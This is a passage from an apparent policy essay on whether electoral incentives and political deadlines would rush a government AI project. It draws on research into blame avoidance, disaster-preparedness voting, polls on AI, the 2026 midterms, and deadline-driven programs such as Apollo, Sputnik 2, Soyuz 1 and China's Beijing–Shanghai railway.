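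*Partisan disparities in the funding of science in the United States* (Furnas, Fishman and colleagues, 2025) covers the amounts Congress enacted each year from 1980 to 2020 for 171 federal science and research accounts at 27 agencies, including military research. After allowing for the size of the federal budget, accounts received about $150 million more on average when Republicans controlled the House, and $100 million more under a Republican president. These differences stayed similar in size but lost statistical significance when the researchers added further controls, including one for presidential election years. That control was meant to make the party comparison fairer, and the article does not present it as a test of election timing.

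Their data could support such a test, but not a strong one. The period includes only about ten presidential elections, and studying 171 accounts does not add to that number. The American fiscal year begins on October 1, so a November election falls in its second month. A researcher would have to decide whether to look for the president's influence in that year's budget or the one before. Philips found that such decisions about how to code an election affect the size of the cycle a study reports.

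Economic conditions would also complicate a test of whether elections affect research spending. In 26 OECD countries between 1995 and 2015, public research spending on average rose in good times and fell in bad ones, although it moved the opposite way in Europe's leading innovators. An election during a recession might therefore appear to reduce research spending when the recession was responsible.

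Furnas and colleagues also show why a test limited to research grants would miss a lot of spending. As of 2019, the accounts they studied had more than $1.5 trillion in outstanding obligations to contractors, compared with $370 billion in grants and similar awards. A government AI project would buy most of its computing power, construction and engineering from contractors, so its spending would fall mainly under contracts. A president may also find it easier to time contracts than grants that depend on scientific review.

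### From money to pace and safety

Even a clear election effect on research budgets would be weak evidence about the pace of the work. Furnas and colleagues prefer to study what Congress enacts partly because the actual spending can take years to follow. Money approved before an election might pay for chips that arrive after it, in which case the politician can announce the funding early without speeding up the engineers' work.

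National totals can also hide a large change in one program. In an economy of $30 trillion, doubling the budget of a $20 billion AI project would add about 0.07 percent of GDP. Afonso and colleagues could barely detect a larger increase in public investment using 25 years of data from 27 countries. The weak averages in the meta-analyses therefore don't rule out a president rapidly expanding a favorite project.

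The link to safety is even weaker, because the same increase in spending could fund a faster training run or a second team to test the model before release.

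## What voters reward and punish

Budget figures show what governments do before an election, but not how voters respond. The claim that elections would hurry an AI project assumes that voters reward breakthroughs more than they punish accidents. Nobody has measured either effect for AI, and the earlier worked example used invented numbers for both. Research on other policies suggests which results win or lose votes. Polls and the American midterm elections of November 2026 offer some early evidence about AI.

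### Blame and credit

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' negativity bias, their greater sensitivity to actual or possible losses than to gains. If a policy gives half the voters $100 and costs the other half $100, the losers are more likely to remember it on election day. Fear of blame could therefore slow an AI project if voters worried more about an accident, or speed it up if they worried more about falling behind China.

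Weaver listed several ways politicians escape blame, including keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat and passing the decision to someone else. Christopher Hood's book *The Blame Game* (2011) developed the idea further. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) use Hood's distinction between "blame makers" and "blame takers". In Hood's account, officials can dispute what happened, give someone else formal responsibility, or choose the policies that are hardest to criticize. In an AI project, they might call an accident unforeseeable, have a contractor run the training, or insist on a written procedure whether or not it makes the system safer.

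Passing responsibility to someone else could help safety or harm it. A president who doesn't want to answer for a risky decision may be glad to give an independent board control of a safety gate. But if the president can blame a contractor for an accident, they have less to fear from one and so less reason to slow down.

Managers below the leader may face a harsher version of the same incentives. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* reports that Nielsen and Moynihan found performance data made elected officials more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the results were poor. A manager who expects blame for an accident and no credit for speed will probably be careful. But if the leader counts a missed deadline as a poor result, the same manager has a reason to hurry.

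Leaders may also overestimate how much they gain by shifting blame. The website PoliSciData summarizes experiments in which Miller and Reeves found that people thought better of an executive who accepted responsibility for a crisis than of one who deflected it, and better still of one who avoided the crisis. If accepting responsibility reduces the punishment, a leader loses fewer votes over an accident than it first appears, which weakens the electoral argument for caution.

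Weaver later argued, in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), that politics dominated by negative messages tends to end in stalemate. For an AI project, that could mean that nobody dares either to cancel it or to approve the next step.

### Disaster relief and preparedness

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters reward a government for preventing harm. They used records of disaster damage and federal spending in American counties, along with results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, to estimate whether the president's party did better in a county after more federal money went there. They accounted for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election.

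Healy and Malhotra found that disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. They estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and planning for hurricanes, had no detectable effect on the vote.

Preparedness spending did reduce damage. A 1 percent increase over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for every dollar. Healy and Malhotra estimated the total benefit at about $15 per dollar after including later cycles and allowing for interest and depreciation. These figures are averages, and they note that the next project might save less if the government has already funded the most urgent ones.

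Federal spending favored the disaster relief that voters reward over the preparedness that saves money. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that the agency paid more attention to relief partly because critics had focused on the government's failure to help victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew.

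Healy and Malhotra found little sign that impatience explained the result, although their title includes the word "myopic". Voters did not reward preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term. They seemed to respond to whether they received money themselves. Healy and Malhotra estimated that increasing direct payments from $1 to $10 per person was worth about 0.9 points, while relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect.

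A safety test that prevents an AI accident is like preparedness, so a leader should expect little reward for it. If voters mainly reward what they personally receive, a powerful new model might also win few votes until it brought them something they could use or a payment from a public stake in AI companies. Leaders would then have much less electoral reason to hurry.

The study offers less evidence about how voters would punish an AI accident. Disaster damage had no statistically clear effect on the vote for the president's party, although the estimated loss of votes roughly doubled when Healy and Malhotra looked only at the year before the election. Voters may forgive a president for a hurricane more easily than for an accident in a project the government chose to run.

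*Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief based on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Support for a policy doesn't always affect how people vote. But if the brief is right, politicians neglect prevention partly because they misjudge voters. A leader could make the same mistake with AI and rush a project to win credit that voters would not give.

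### Why people discount future benefits

Voters may undervalue a benefit that comes years later because they are impatient or because they don't believe the promise. Politicians can't do much about impatience, but they may be able to make a promise more believable.

Jacobs and Matthews (2012) compared these explanations in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, using an online survey experiment run in two waves in 2008. Participants read about a reform of Social Security, the American public pension program, that would raise taxes and cut benefits slightly now to avoid much larger tax increases and benefit cuts later. The researchers randomly varied how many years away the crisis was.

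An earlier paper, *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008), covers the first wave of 1,067 people. On a scale from 0 to 1, support was 0.101 higher when the crisis was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away. The difference between 5 and 10 years was 0.053, which was only weakly significant. These effects are moderate. Average support was just 0.40, so it would have been difficult to win support for the reform at any date.

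Trust in government explained most of the effect of timing on support for the reform. People who trusted the government to use money wisely supported the reform about equally whenever its benefits would arrive, while people with little trust were much less willing to wait. *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013) reports that telling some participants the reform would be easy to carry out also reduced the effect of timing. It reports little evidence that people cared less about the future or worried about dying before the benefits arrived.

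The evidence about trust is weaker than the evidence about timing because the researchers could assign people a date but not a level of trust, and trusting people may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure. In the first wave, the reassurance barely changed how likely people thought the reform was to work. Later survey research found only a slight preference for earlier benefits and no sign that political trust affected it.

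A pause in AI development would require similar trust, because voters would have to accept a delay now for a reduction in risk that they might never be able to check. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes when the law reserved the money for a particular purpose. By analogy, voters might accept a pause more readily if a law stated what would end it and a body they trusted made the decision, though no one has tested this for AI.

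### The popularity of Apollo

Apollo was less popular in its time than supporters of large government technology programs often remember. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) reports that throughout the 1960s, between 45 and 60 percent of Americans said the government was spending too much on space. A majority thought Apollo was worth its cost in only one poll, which was taken at the time of the first Moon landing in July 1969 and put support at 53 percent.

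That majority did not last. In an April 1970 Harris poll reported by The New Atlantis, 39 percent said landing on the Moon had been worth the money and 56 percent said it had not. Before the landing, opinion had been more evenly divided on the goal itself. In a 1967 Harris poll cited by HuffPost, 43 percent favored putting a man on the Moon and 46 percent opposed it.

Some of the opposition may reflect how pollsters asked the question. According to the National Academies' *Pathways to Exploration* (2014), Gallup told people in 1961 that a Moon landing would cost an estimated $40 billion, or about $225 per person, before asking whether they wanted to spend it. Launius also warns that answers about space funding depend heavily on the wording. Americans have generally liked NASA but preferred to spend the money on something else.

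These polls did not measure votes, and someone who thought Apollo cost too much could still have admired the president who was in office when it succeeded. Even so, Apollo was about as visible and easy to understand as a technical achievement can be. If it won narrow majority support for less than a year, a leader should not count on a new AI model to do better, especially if it is announced long before the vote.

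### What Americans want from AI

In a national poll of 2,140 US adults in late September 2026, 64 percent said that AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said it was developing too quickly.

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

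On these figures, supporting a pause might gain votes. But people can say that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up. During a campaign, opponents would say that a pause helps China, which was also President Trump's reason for rejecting a slowdown.

The poll did not ask whether people would credit the government for a breakthrough or blame it for an accident. The nearest evidence is how they rated politicians' handling of AI. 31 percent approved of Trump's handling and 67 percent disapproved. When asked which party would do better, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans, and 39 percent said they trusted neither. If distrust makes people doubt promises about the future, as Jacobs and Matthews found, either party might struggle to get credit for a pause.

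### Data centers in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and opposition to AI data centers helped shape some of the main races, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Democrats who strongly opposed data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

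The clearest results came from local ballot measures, where voters decided on data centers directly. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that opponents of data centers won 39 of the 41 measures, most of which were bans, moratoriums or zoning restrictions.

The issue's effect on votes for candidates is harder to measure. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from its exit polls that more than half of voters called data centers a major factor, and that large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most Republicans opposed one too, but they still voted mainly for Republicans. In an NBC News poll before the election, only 3 percent named data centers as the country's most important issue. Reason also noted that Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't,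 perhaps because Republican candidates had turned against data centers too.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published were "AI boosters" on its scorecard of votes and statements. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Republicans in Congress were more favorable to data centers than Democrats on average, so a bad year for Republicans would have removed many boosters anyway. A fair test would compare the losers with Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a claim by the climate campaign group Climate Power that its exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, but the group has an interest in that result.

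Voters' main worry about data centers was higher electricity prices, according to Reason, so the results don't show that they wanted safer models or a pause in training. The results do cast doubt on the idea that a leader could win votes by opening a large data center before an election. Construction is easy to see, but many people thought it would cost them money. A government project could have the same problem, and a leader might respond by hiding the construction or moving it elsewhere instead of slowing the research.

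### Audiences other than voters

Trump kept defending data centers through the campaign. In August, according to Newsweek, he posted that communities should reject them only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor." Trump could not run for president again, so any electoral punishment fell on other Republicans. He may have believed that voters would change their minds, or he may have cared more about the approval of people other than voters.

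Donors are one such audience. Their money can influence a leader who needs it for the next campaign, even when their cause is unpopular. It does not always win the election, however. Newsweek reported that Darlene Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, received $4.5 million of AI money and lost to an opponent who attacked her over data centers. Chow found more generally that well-funded groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. A party's members and officials can also influence a leader, because they choose the party's candidates before other voters have a say.

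Security officials judge a project by what it adds to national power, and their support doesn't depend on the election calendar. The congressional commission that proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" was this kind of audience. A foreign government can also be an audience if a breakthrough is meant to impress or frighten it. In November 1962, President Kennedy told James Webb, the head of NASA, "I am not that interested in space," and said that the spending made sense only as a way to reach the Moon before the Russians. Launius concludes that Cold War rivalry, not public demand, produced Apollo. He later argued that public support mattered less to NASA than most people had claimed, and that a small base of supporters had advanced its work (abstract in Cowing, 2018, *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal*).

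Leaders may also hope for credit from later generations, and a president who does can ignore a hostile poll. By 2019, 60 percent of Americans said the space program's benefits justified its cost, according to AP-NORC's *Space Exploration* (2019). Just after the launch of Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight around the Moon, 62 percent said the same about sending people into space, according to Edwards-Levy's *Would you go to the moon?*.

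## Apollo: what the archives show about a political deadline

Few government programs with a political deadline have left fuller records than Apollo. Historians can read the memos in which officials settled the date and listen to President Kennedy discussing it with James Webb, the head of NASA. The records also show how the date affected engineers' tests, which historians could not learn from budget figures or polls.

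### How 1967 became the end of the decade

On April 12, 1961, Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Eight days later, in his *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson whether any space program promised "dramatic results in which we could win." He also asked whether people were working 24 hours a day on existing programs and, if not, why not. None of his questions concerned elections or the danger to crews.

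In February, NASA's planners thought a landing would be possible between 1968 and 1971, according to the space historian John Logsdon in *Project Apollo*. In April, assuming a much larger national effort, the agency named 1967 as the earliest possible date. Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, told Kennedy that a landing could come in 1966 or 1967. Politics may also have influenced the choice of 1967. American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position* cites an interview with Robert Seamans, then NASA's general manager, as evidence that American leaders expected a Soviet space spectacular that year for the fiftieth anniversary of the communist revolution.

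Webb knew how often space projects ran late and suggested promising a landing by the end of the decade, which gave NASA two more years. The White House agreed, and on May 25 Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a landing "before this decade is out."

Even with a second term, Kennedy would have left office in January 1969. He would have been president for a landing in 1967, but the wording he accepted allowed it to happen under a successor. That is hard to explain if he mainly wanted to preside over the landing, though he could still gain from the promise itself. American Spacecraft's *An Assessment of the Decision* quotes Logsdon's view that the United States undercut Soviet space successes largely by announcing that it would compete.

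NASA's engineers worked to the earlier date internally, while the president answered to the public for a later one. In a White House meeting on November 21, 1962, Webb said the agency was aiming for late 1967 or early 1968 and wanted some leeway within the decade. His deputy, Hugh Dryden, opposed publicly committing to 1967 but favored the tightest possible internal schedule to keep the pressure on, according to the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*.

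### Rivalry and votes in the White House recordings

Kennedy had called the 1962 meeting partly because Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, wanted more than $400 million extra, which he thought could bring the first landing forward from October 1967 to May 1967. Webb doubted that the money would save much time, and Seamans warned that a crash program could take longer if it ran into trouble. Three weeks earlier, Webb had told Kennedy that a landing in late 1966 would require a "crash, high-risk effort."

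Kennedy wanted the landing to be NASA's top priority for "political reasons, international political reasons," and said that finishing six months behind the Soviet Union would be very serious. Yet he did not add money or order a faster schedule, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*. Apollo already had a "DX" rating, which gave it priority for scarce resources but did not increase its budget. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission later proposed the same rating for AI.

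The strongest evidence about elections is a recording from September 18, 1963, released by the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library (2011). Kennedy expected to defend Apollo in the 1964 campaign after about a year and a half without a major American success in space. He asked Webb whether the landing would happen during a second term, and Webb said it would not. Kennedy said space had lost much of its glamour and the program brought few political benefits.

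Kennedy wanted to defend Apollo's cost by stressing the program's military uses, and did not ask for a faster landing. Webb asked whether putting a military officer in charge would help in the 1964 election, but Kennedy did not want to do that yet. The election was changing how he planned to present Apollo, though he had little hope of moving the landing ahead of the vote. A president might be better able to hurry an AI project, because developers can release a model at many stages of its development, whereas NASA needed a complete spacecraft to land on the Moon.

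Two days after that conversation, Kennedy proposed a joint American and Soviet expedition to the Moon in a speech to the United Nations. Costs and criticism were rising, and some of his advisers wanted to delay the landing, mainly to save money, as Logsdon told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2011). But cost may not have been Kennedy's main reason, since he had already suggested a joint expedition to Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in June 1961, ten days after announcing the Moon goal. In Issues in Science and Technology's *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today* (2011), Logsdon writes that Kennedy was bothered by the costs and also saw cooperation as a way to reduce tensions after the Cuban missile crisis. The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* describes a different view, that of historian Giles Alston, who argued that Kennedy would have consulted Congress first if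 he had been worried about its support for Apollo.

The offer upset some of Apollo's strongest supporters. Albert Thomas, a congressman from Houston, where NASA was building its new spacecraft center, asked Kennedy to clarify his position. Thomas chaired the House subcommittee that controlled NASA's money, and around this time it came within one vote of cutting the agency's budget from the $5.7 billion the administration had requested to $4.2 billion. Kennedy had presented Apollo as a race, and his supporters had less reason to pay for one if he was willing to share the prize. Hadshar and Davidson foresee a similar difficulty for a government that centralizes AI development to beat China.

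A government can hurry because it believes it has a rival, even if the rival has not started. Soviet leaders did not approve a program to land people on the Moon until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's announcement, and American intelligence had found no firm sign of one before that year.

Kennedy's budget office was still reviewing whether to slow or cancel Apollo when he was assassinated in November 1963. The review, finished a week later, recommended continuing. His death made the program a memorial to him, and serious interest in a joint mission with the Soviet Union soon faded.

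### Money and testing

Congress increased NASA's budget by 89 percent in the first year of the new program and by another 101 percent in the second. Webb told Kennedy in late 1962 that the lunar program took about three quarters of the agency's budget. Spending rose more slowly than the budget because contractors needed time to hire and build.

| Fiscal year | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 |
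|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA spending ($ billion) | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

NASA's spending peaked in 1966 at about 0.75 percent of GDP, up from a little over 0.1 percent in 1961. The same share of a $30 trillion economy would be about $225 billion a year. Spending fell in each of the three fiscal years before the landing, including the one that contained the 1968 presidential election. That is how spending falls when a construction project passes its most expensive stage, and it shows little sign of a political budget cycle.

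The program fell behind schedule despite its funding. In September 1963 George Mueller, who had just replaced Holmes, asked two experienced NASA engineers for a confidential assessment. They concluded that NASA was unlikely to reach the Moon by the end of the decade without taking unacceptable risks, and expected the first landing attempt in about late 1971. Seamans found their briefing unsatisfactory. Logsdon reports that, by some accounts, Seamans asked for the material to be destroyed so that nobody else would learn its conclusions.

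Mueller changed how NASA tested the Saturn V, the rocket that would carry crews to the Moon, instead of seeking a later deadline from the president. Engineers normally proved one stage of a new rocket before adding the next. Under Mueller's "all-up" approach, the first flight would use working versions of every stage and carry a complete spacecraft. He cut the planned uncrewed Saturn V flights from six to three, and NASA flew only two before putting a crew on board.

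Wernher von Braun's rocket team was incredulous at first but could not produce a compelling argument against the plan, particularly with the deadline so close. Von Braun accepted it on condition that NASA also prepare fallbacks. He later said that the first landing could not have happened as early as 1969 without the plan.

All-up testing tested more of the rocket on each flight, but it required fewer flights, which gave engineers fewer chances to see an occasional fault. If a fault appears in one launch in five, and launches are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that it will not appear in two flights and about a 26 percent chance that it will not appear in six. The real difference was probably smaller, since early flights in a step-by-step program would not have tested every stage. The deadline clearly influenced a decision about testing, but the engineers who made that decision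 had technical reasons for it, and the rocket carried every crew safely.

The spacecraft had more obvious problems. In late 1965 Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who directed Apollo from NASA headquarters, led a review of North American Aviation, which was building the command module (the crew cabin) and the rocket's second stage. He told the company's president that he was not satisfied with progress on either. His team criticized late deliveries, rising costs and poor workmanship, so the company had to improve the quality of its work while also speeding it up.

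### The fire and the halt

On January 27, 1967, a fire broke out in the command module during a rehearsal on the launch pad, killing the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. Technicians had filled the sealed cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and many materials burn fiercely in those conditions. The hatch opened inward, and the crew could not get it open in time. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel.

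The review board reported on April 5. It could not establish exactly what had started the fire, but it listed six conditions that had led to the disaster, including the oxygen, the flammable materials in the cabin, vulnerable wiring and the lack of a quick way out. Schedule pressure was not on the list, but the board did record several signs of hurry. North American had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes still to make. NASA issued a 209-page revision of the test procedure on the evening before the test, which left the staff too little time to learn it. The board concluded that the revision had not contributed to the accident.

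The deadline is a likely reason that people were working on an unfinished spacecraft with instructions they had barely read. But the worst error was misjudging the danger of pure oxygen. NASA had used it in the Mercury and Gemini spacecraft without a fire, and that success probably did as much as haste to make the danger seem acceptable.

NASA did not fly another crew until October 1968, almost 21 months after the fire. NASA's leaders decided when to resume flights, under the president's authority, because no outside regulator could ground Apollo. Webb also persuaded President Johnson to let NASA run the inquiry. Congress held hearings and later created a safety panel that could advise NASA but not stop a launch.

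The halt was close to what is meant by a pause in AI development, because NASA would not fly a crew until it had corrected the faults. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced flammable materials and changed the cabin's atmosphere on the launch pad. But NASA halted only after three men had died. Phillips had reported serious problems at North American more than a year earlier, and NASA had responded by pressing the company to improve while work continued. His review did not identify the danger of fire, so a halt then might not have prevented the deaths.

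The Moon goal survived partly because Webb had asked for those two extra years in 1961. NASA's analysis estimates that the fire delayed the schedule by more than a year, which would have made a public promise of 1967 impossible to keep. The halt also delayed the landing less than it might have, because the lunar module was not ready for a landing until summer 1969. NASA's analysis attributes the module's lateness to basic technical problems that more money could not have solved. Engineers could also continue uncrewed flights, and the Saturn V first flew in November 1967. A pause is easier for a leader to accept when other parts of the project can carry on and the deadline is still within reach. An AI project that paused its main training run might have less useful work to do in the meantime, although it could use the time for safety research.

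### The decision to send Apollo 8 to the Moon

By August 1968, the delay to the lunar module threatened to hold up the next flights. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft program, proposed sending the command module to the Moon without it. The flight would give NASA experience navigating and communicating near the Moon while work on the lunar module continued. American intelligence also thought the Soviet Union might soon send a crew around the Moon, and an uncrewed Soviet spacecraft made that trip in September.

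The plan was risky. The Saturn V had flown only twice. On the second flight, in April 1968, it shook severely, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart. NASA's engineers believed they had found and corrected the causes, but they did not test the whole rocket in another uncrewed flight. Without a lunar module, the crew would also depend on a single main engine to leave lunar orbit.

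NASA made its final decision only after Apollo 7, the first crewed flight since the fire, had tested the redesigned command module in Earth orbit that October. Waiting for the test was a safeguard, although NASA wanted to fly and also judged the evidence. American Spacecraft's *Key Documents in Apollo History* dates the memo on the choice of mission to November 11, six days after the presidential election. NASA announced the plan on November 12, and the crew entered lunar orbit on Christmas Eve.

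If officials had wanted the mission to win votes for Johnson's party, they could have publicized it before the election. The lunar module's delay, the approaching end of the decade and the fear of a Soviet success explain the timing better. These reasons still amount to schedule pressure. That pressure came from Kennedy's deadline, which continued to influence decisions almost five years after his death, when he had nothing more to gain from it.

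Apollo 8 succeeded, but one success is weak evidence that the risk was small. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in April 1970, the crew survived by using the lunar module as a lifeboat. Apollo 8 flew without a lunar module, so its crew could not have done the same.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Apollo's planners knew in 1961 roughly what they had to build. Logsdon argues in *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers* (1970) that a government should attempt such a program only when it can be confident at the start that the goal is technically feasible. The Moon landing met that test because it needed no scientific breakthrough. A government AI project might set a date for a capability that nobody knows how to produce, or for a safety method that does not yet exist. Its leaders would then have much less basis for deciding how many extra years to allow.

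Apollo had a clear goal, so the deadline pressure also ended once NASA met it with the Apollo 11 landing in July 1969. The program then lost momentum, and the White House canceled the last planned flights. In an AI project without such a clear goal, officials could keep setting new deadlines, and rivals could keep giving them reasons to do so.

The most important difference for safety is that Apollo's main risks fell on astronauts who had volunteered and understood much of the danger, and who could join their colleagues in pressing for changes to the spacecraft. An AI accident could harm people who might never have heard of the project and would have no place in its meetings.

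One of Apollo's risks did fall on people outside the program. Scientists could not rule out that organisms from the Moon would harm life on Earth, and in 1962 an advisory group at the National Academy of Sciences urged NASA to prepare a quarantine for returning crews and samples. According to Logsdon, the agency did little in response, and the scientists repeated their concerns in 1964. By 1965 NASA realized that it would need an elaborate laboratory for the quarantine. In March 1969, a few months before the first landing, critics told Congress that the agency was not applying its precautions carefully enough, and it seemed for a time that NASA might have to delay Apollo 11. The agency satisfied Congress and launched on the planned date. The Moon turned out to have no life, so nobody learned whether the quarantine would have worked.

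## Other programs tied to political dates

Kennedy gave NASA more than eight years and a deadline with some slack. Other leaders have chosen fixed dates, such as the anniversary of a revolution, and sometimes left only weeks to meet them. The table compares six programs on four questions.

| Program | Who set the date | What it marked | Which checks changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
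| Sputnik 2, a Soviet satellite carrying a dog (1957) | Nikita Khrushchev, perhaps with his chief designer's encouragement | Fortieth anniversary of the Revolution | Engineers skipped the preliminary design | Reached orbit on time, but the dog died within hours |
| Soyuz 1, a Soviet crewed spacecraft (1967) | Disputed, though party leaders wanted an early flight | May Day, roughly | A cosmonaut flew before any uncrewed test had fully succeeded | The cosmonaut died |
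| Beijing–Shanghai railway (2011) | Chinese officials | Ninetieth anniversary of the Communist Party | Unknown | Opened a year early, then had power failures |
| Space shuttle *Challenger* (1986) | NASA | Nothing, only a crowded flight schedule | Managers overrode engineers' advice about the cold | Seven astronauts died |
| Artemis Moon landing (date set in 2019) | The White House | No anniversary, but 2024 was an election year | NASA did not fully compare alternative plans | NASA missed the date and now aims for 2028 |
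| Test reactors (2026) | President Trump | 250th anniversary of American independence | The Energy Department authorized the reactors itself | Four reactors met a goal set for three |

### Soviet anniversaries

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. About a week later, the government formally approved a second satellite, to be launched before the anniversary of the October Revolution on November 7. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, had less than four weeks to build it.

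RussianSpaceWeb's *Decision to fly a dog on the second artificial satellite* reports that participants disagreed about who wanted the rush. Boris Chertok, one of Korolev's deputies, wrote that Khrushchev insisted on the date after Korolev warned of a launch disaster. Khrushchev's son Sergei said his father only asked whether a launch was possible, and Korolev seized on the idea. In *The USSR orbits second artificial satellite with dog Laika onboard*, Zak says he thinks Korolev was probably happy to go ahead and used the story of Khrushchev's order to make his staff work harder. In that case, the date was useful to a manager who already wanted to go faster, as political dates can be.

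According to Chertok, the team built most of the satellite from sketches, with engineers helping workers on the factory floor. But they adapted the dog cabin from earlier research rockets, and had apparently drafted plans to orbit a dog at least a year before.

Sputnik 2 lifted off on November 3. The cabin overheated and killed the dog, Laika, after a few hours, but the public did not learn this until 2002, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Laika Declassified*. Soviet leaders therefore had a successful launch for the anniversary and avoided public blame for the cabin failure.

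The consequences were worse a decade later with Soyuz 1, the first crewed flight of a new spacecraft. It was meant to dock in orbit with a second spacecraft carrying three more cosmonauts. All three uncrewed tests had gone badly. The first spacecraft did not survive reentry, the second test ended in an explosion that destroyed the launch pad, and the third spacecraft ended up at the bottom of a lake with a hole in its heat shield. Most of the engineers still recommended flying a crew next. Vladimir Komarov took off in April 1967 and died a day later when his parachutes failed.

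Historians disagree about how far politicians forced that decision. According to The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and Dmitry Ustinov, who oversaw the space program for the party, applied a great deal of pressure. But RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-1 flight planning* reports that, according to notes by Vasily Mishin, the head of the design bureau, Komarov himself was pressing in January 1967 for crewed flights as soon as possible. A story that Ustinov threatened to strip Komarov of his rank and medals is hard to corroborate. An essay on the website SlavX similarly complains that the most scandalous claims in *Starman*, a popular book, come largely from unnamed people or single witnesses.

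Mishin said in 1990 that officials had always hurried his team, but denied that this caused any mistakes. He was hardly a neutral witness, since he had recommended the flight.

Rivalry with the United States might have led to the same decision even without a holiday, because the Americans had flown ten crewed Gemini missions since the last Soviet cosmonaut went into space. But May Day helps to explain why another uncrewed test had so little appeal, since it would not have marked the holiday as well as a crewed flight. An AI project that had to deliver a success for its leader on a fixed date would have a similar reason to prefer releasing a model to testing it again.

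Flying Komarov broke a basic rule of early spaceflight, that an uncrewed mission should succeed completely before a person goes up. At least three officials objected to the launch at various stages, though none of them suspected the parachute. Following the rule might still have saved Komarov. According to The Space Review, the official inquiry concluded that the difference in pressure between the cabin and the thin air outside had squeezed the parachute's container and jammed the parachute. The three test flights could not have revealed this, because two ended before the parachute was needed and the hole in the third spacecraft had let the pressure equalize.

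Another uncrewed flight with an intact cabin would probably have exposed the fault, although the parachute had worked in at least four drop tests. Safety gates are valuable partly because they can catch faults nobody thought of. Soyuz 2 had the same fault, so its crew would probably have died too if problems aboard Soyuz 1 had not led officials to cancel its launch.

### Chinese railways

Khrushchev and Brezhnev did not have to win competitive elections, and neither do China's leaders, but all of them have had occasions to celebrate. Reuters reported that Premier Wen Jiabao boarded the first train on the new high-speed line from Beijing to Shanghai on June 30, 2011, the day before the Communist Party's ninetieth anniversary.

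Builders finished the 1,318-kilometer Beijing-to-Shanghai high-speed line in less than three and a half years. In December 2009 the opening was still planned for 2012, according to *中国高速鉄道プロジェクトについて* (2009), a summary by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT). Trial running began only in mid-May 2011, about six weeks before the line opened, according to Progressive Railroading's *China launches Beijing-to-Shanghai high-speed line* (2011).

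Power failures soon stopped trains twice in three days, as *China's New-Age Bullet Trains Struggle With Power Failures* reported. METRO Magazine's *China's rush to high-speed rail sparks glitches* (2011) described widespread suspicion that officials had rushed the line for the anniversary. That is weak evidence of skipped checks, because lightning caused the first failure and new railways often have faults.

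Two days after the METRO article, one high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. The crash was on a different line, so it can't readily be blamed on the anniversary. According to Beijing Review (2011), lightning had left a signal stuck on green, and the faulty signaling equipment had been in use since September 2009.

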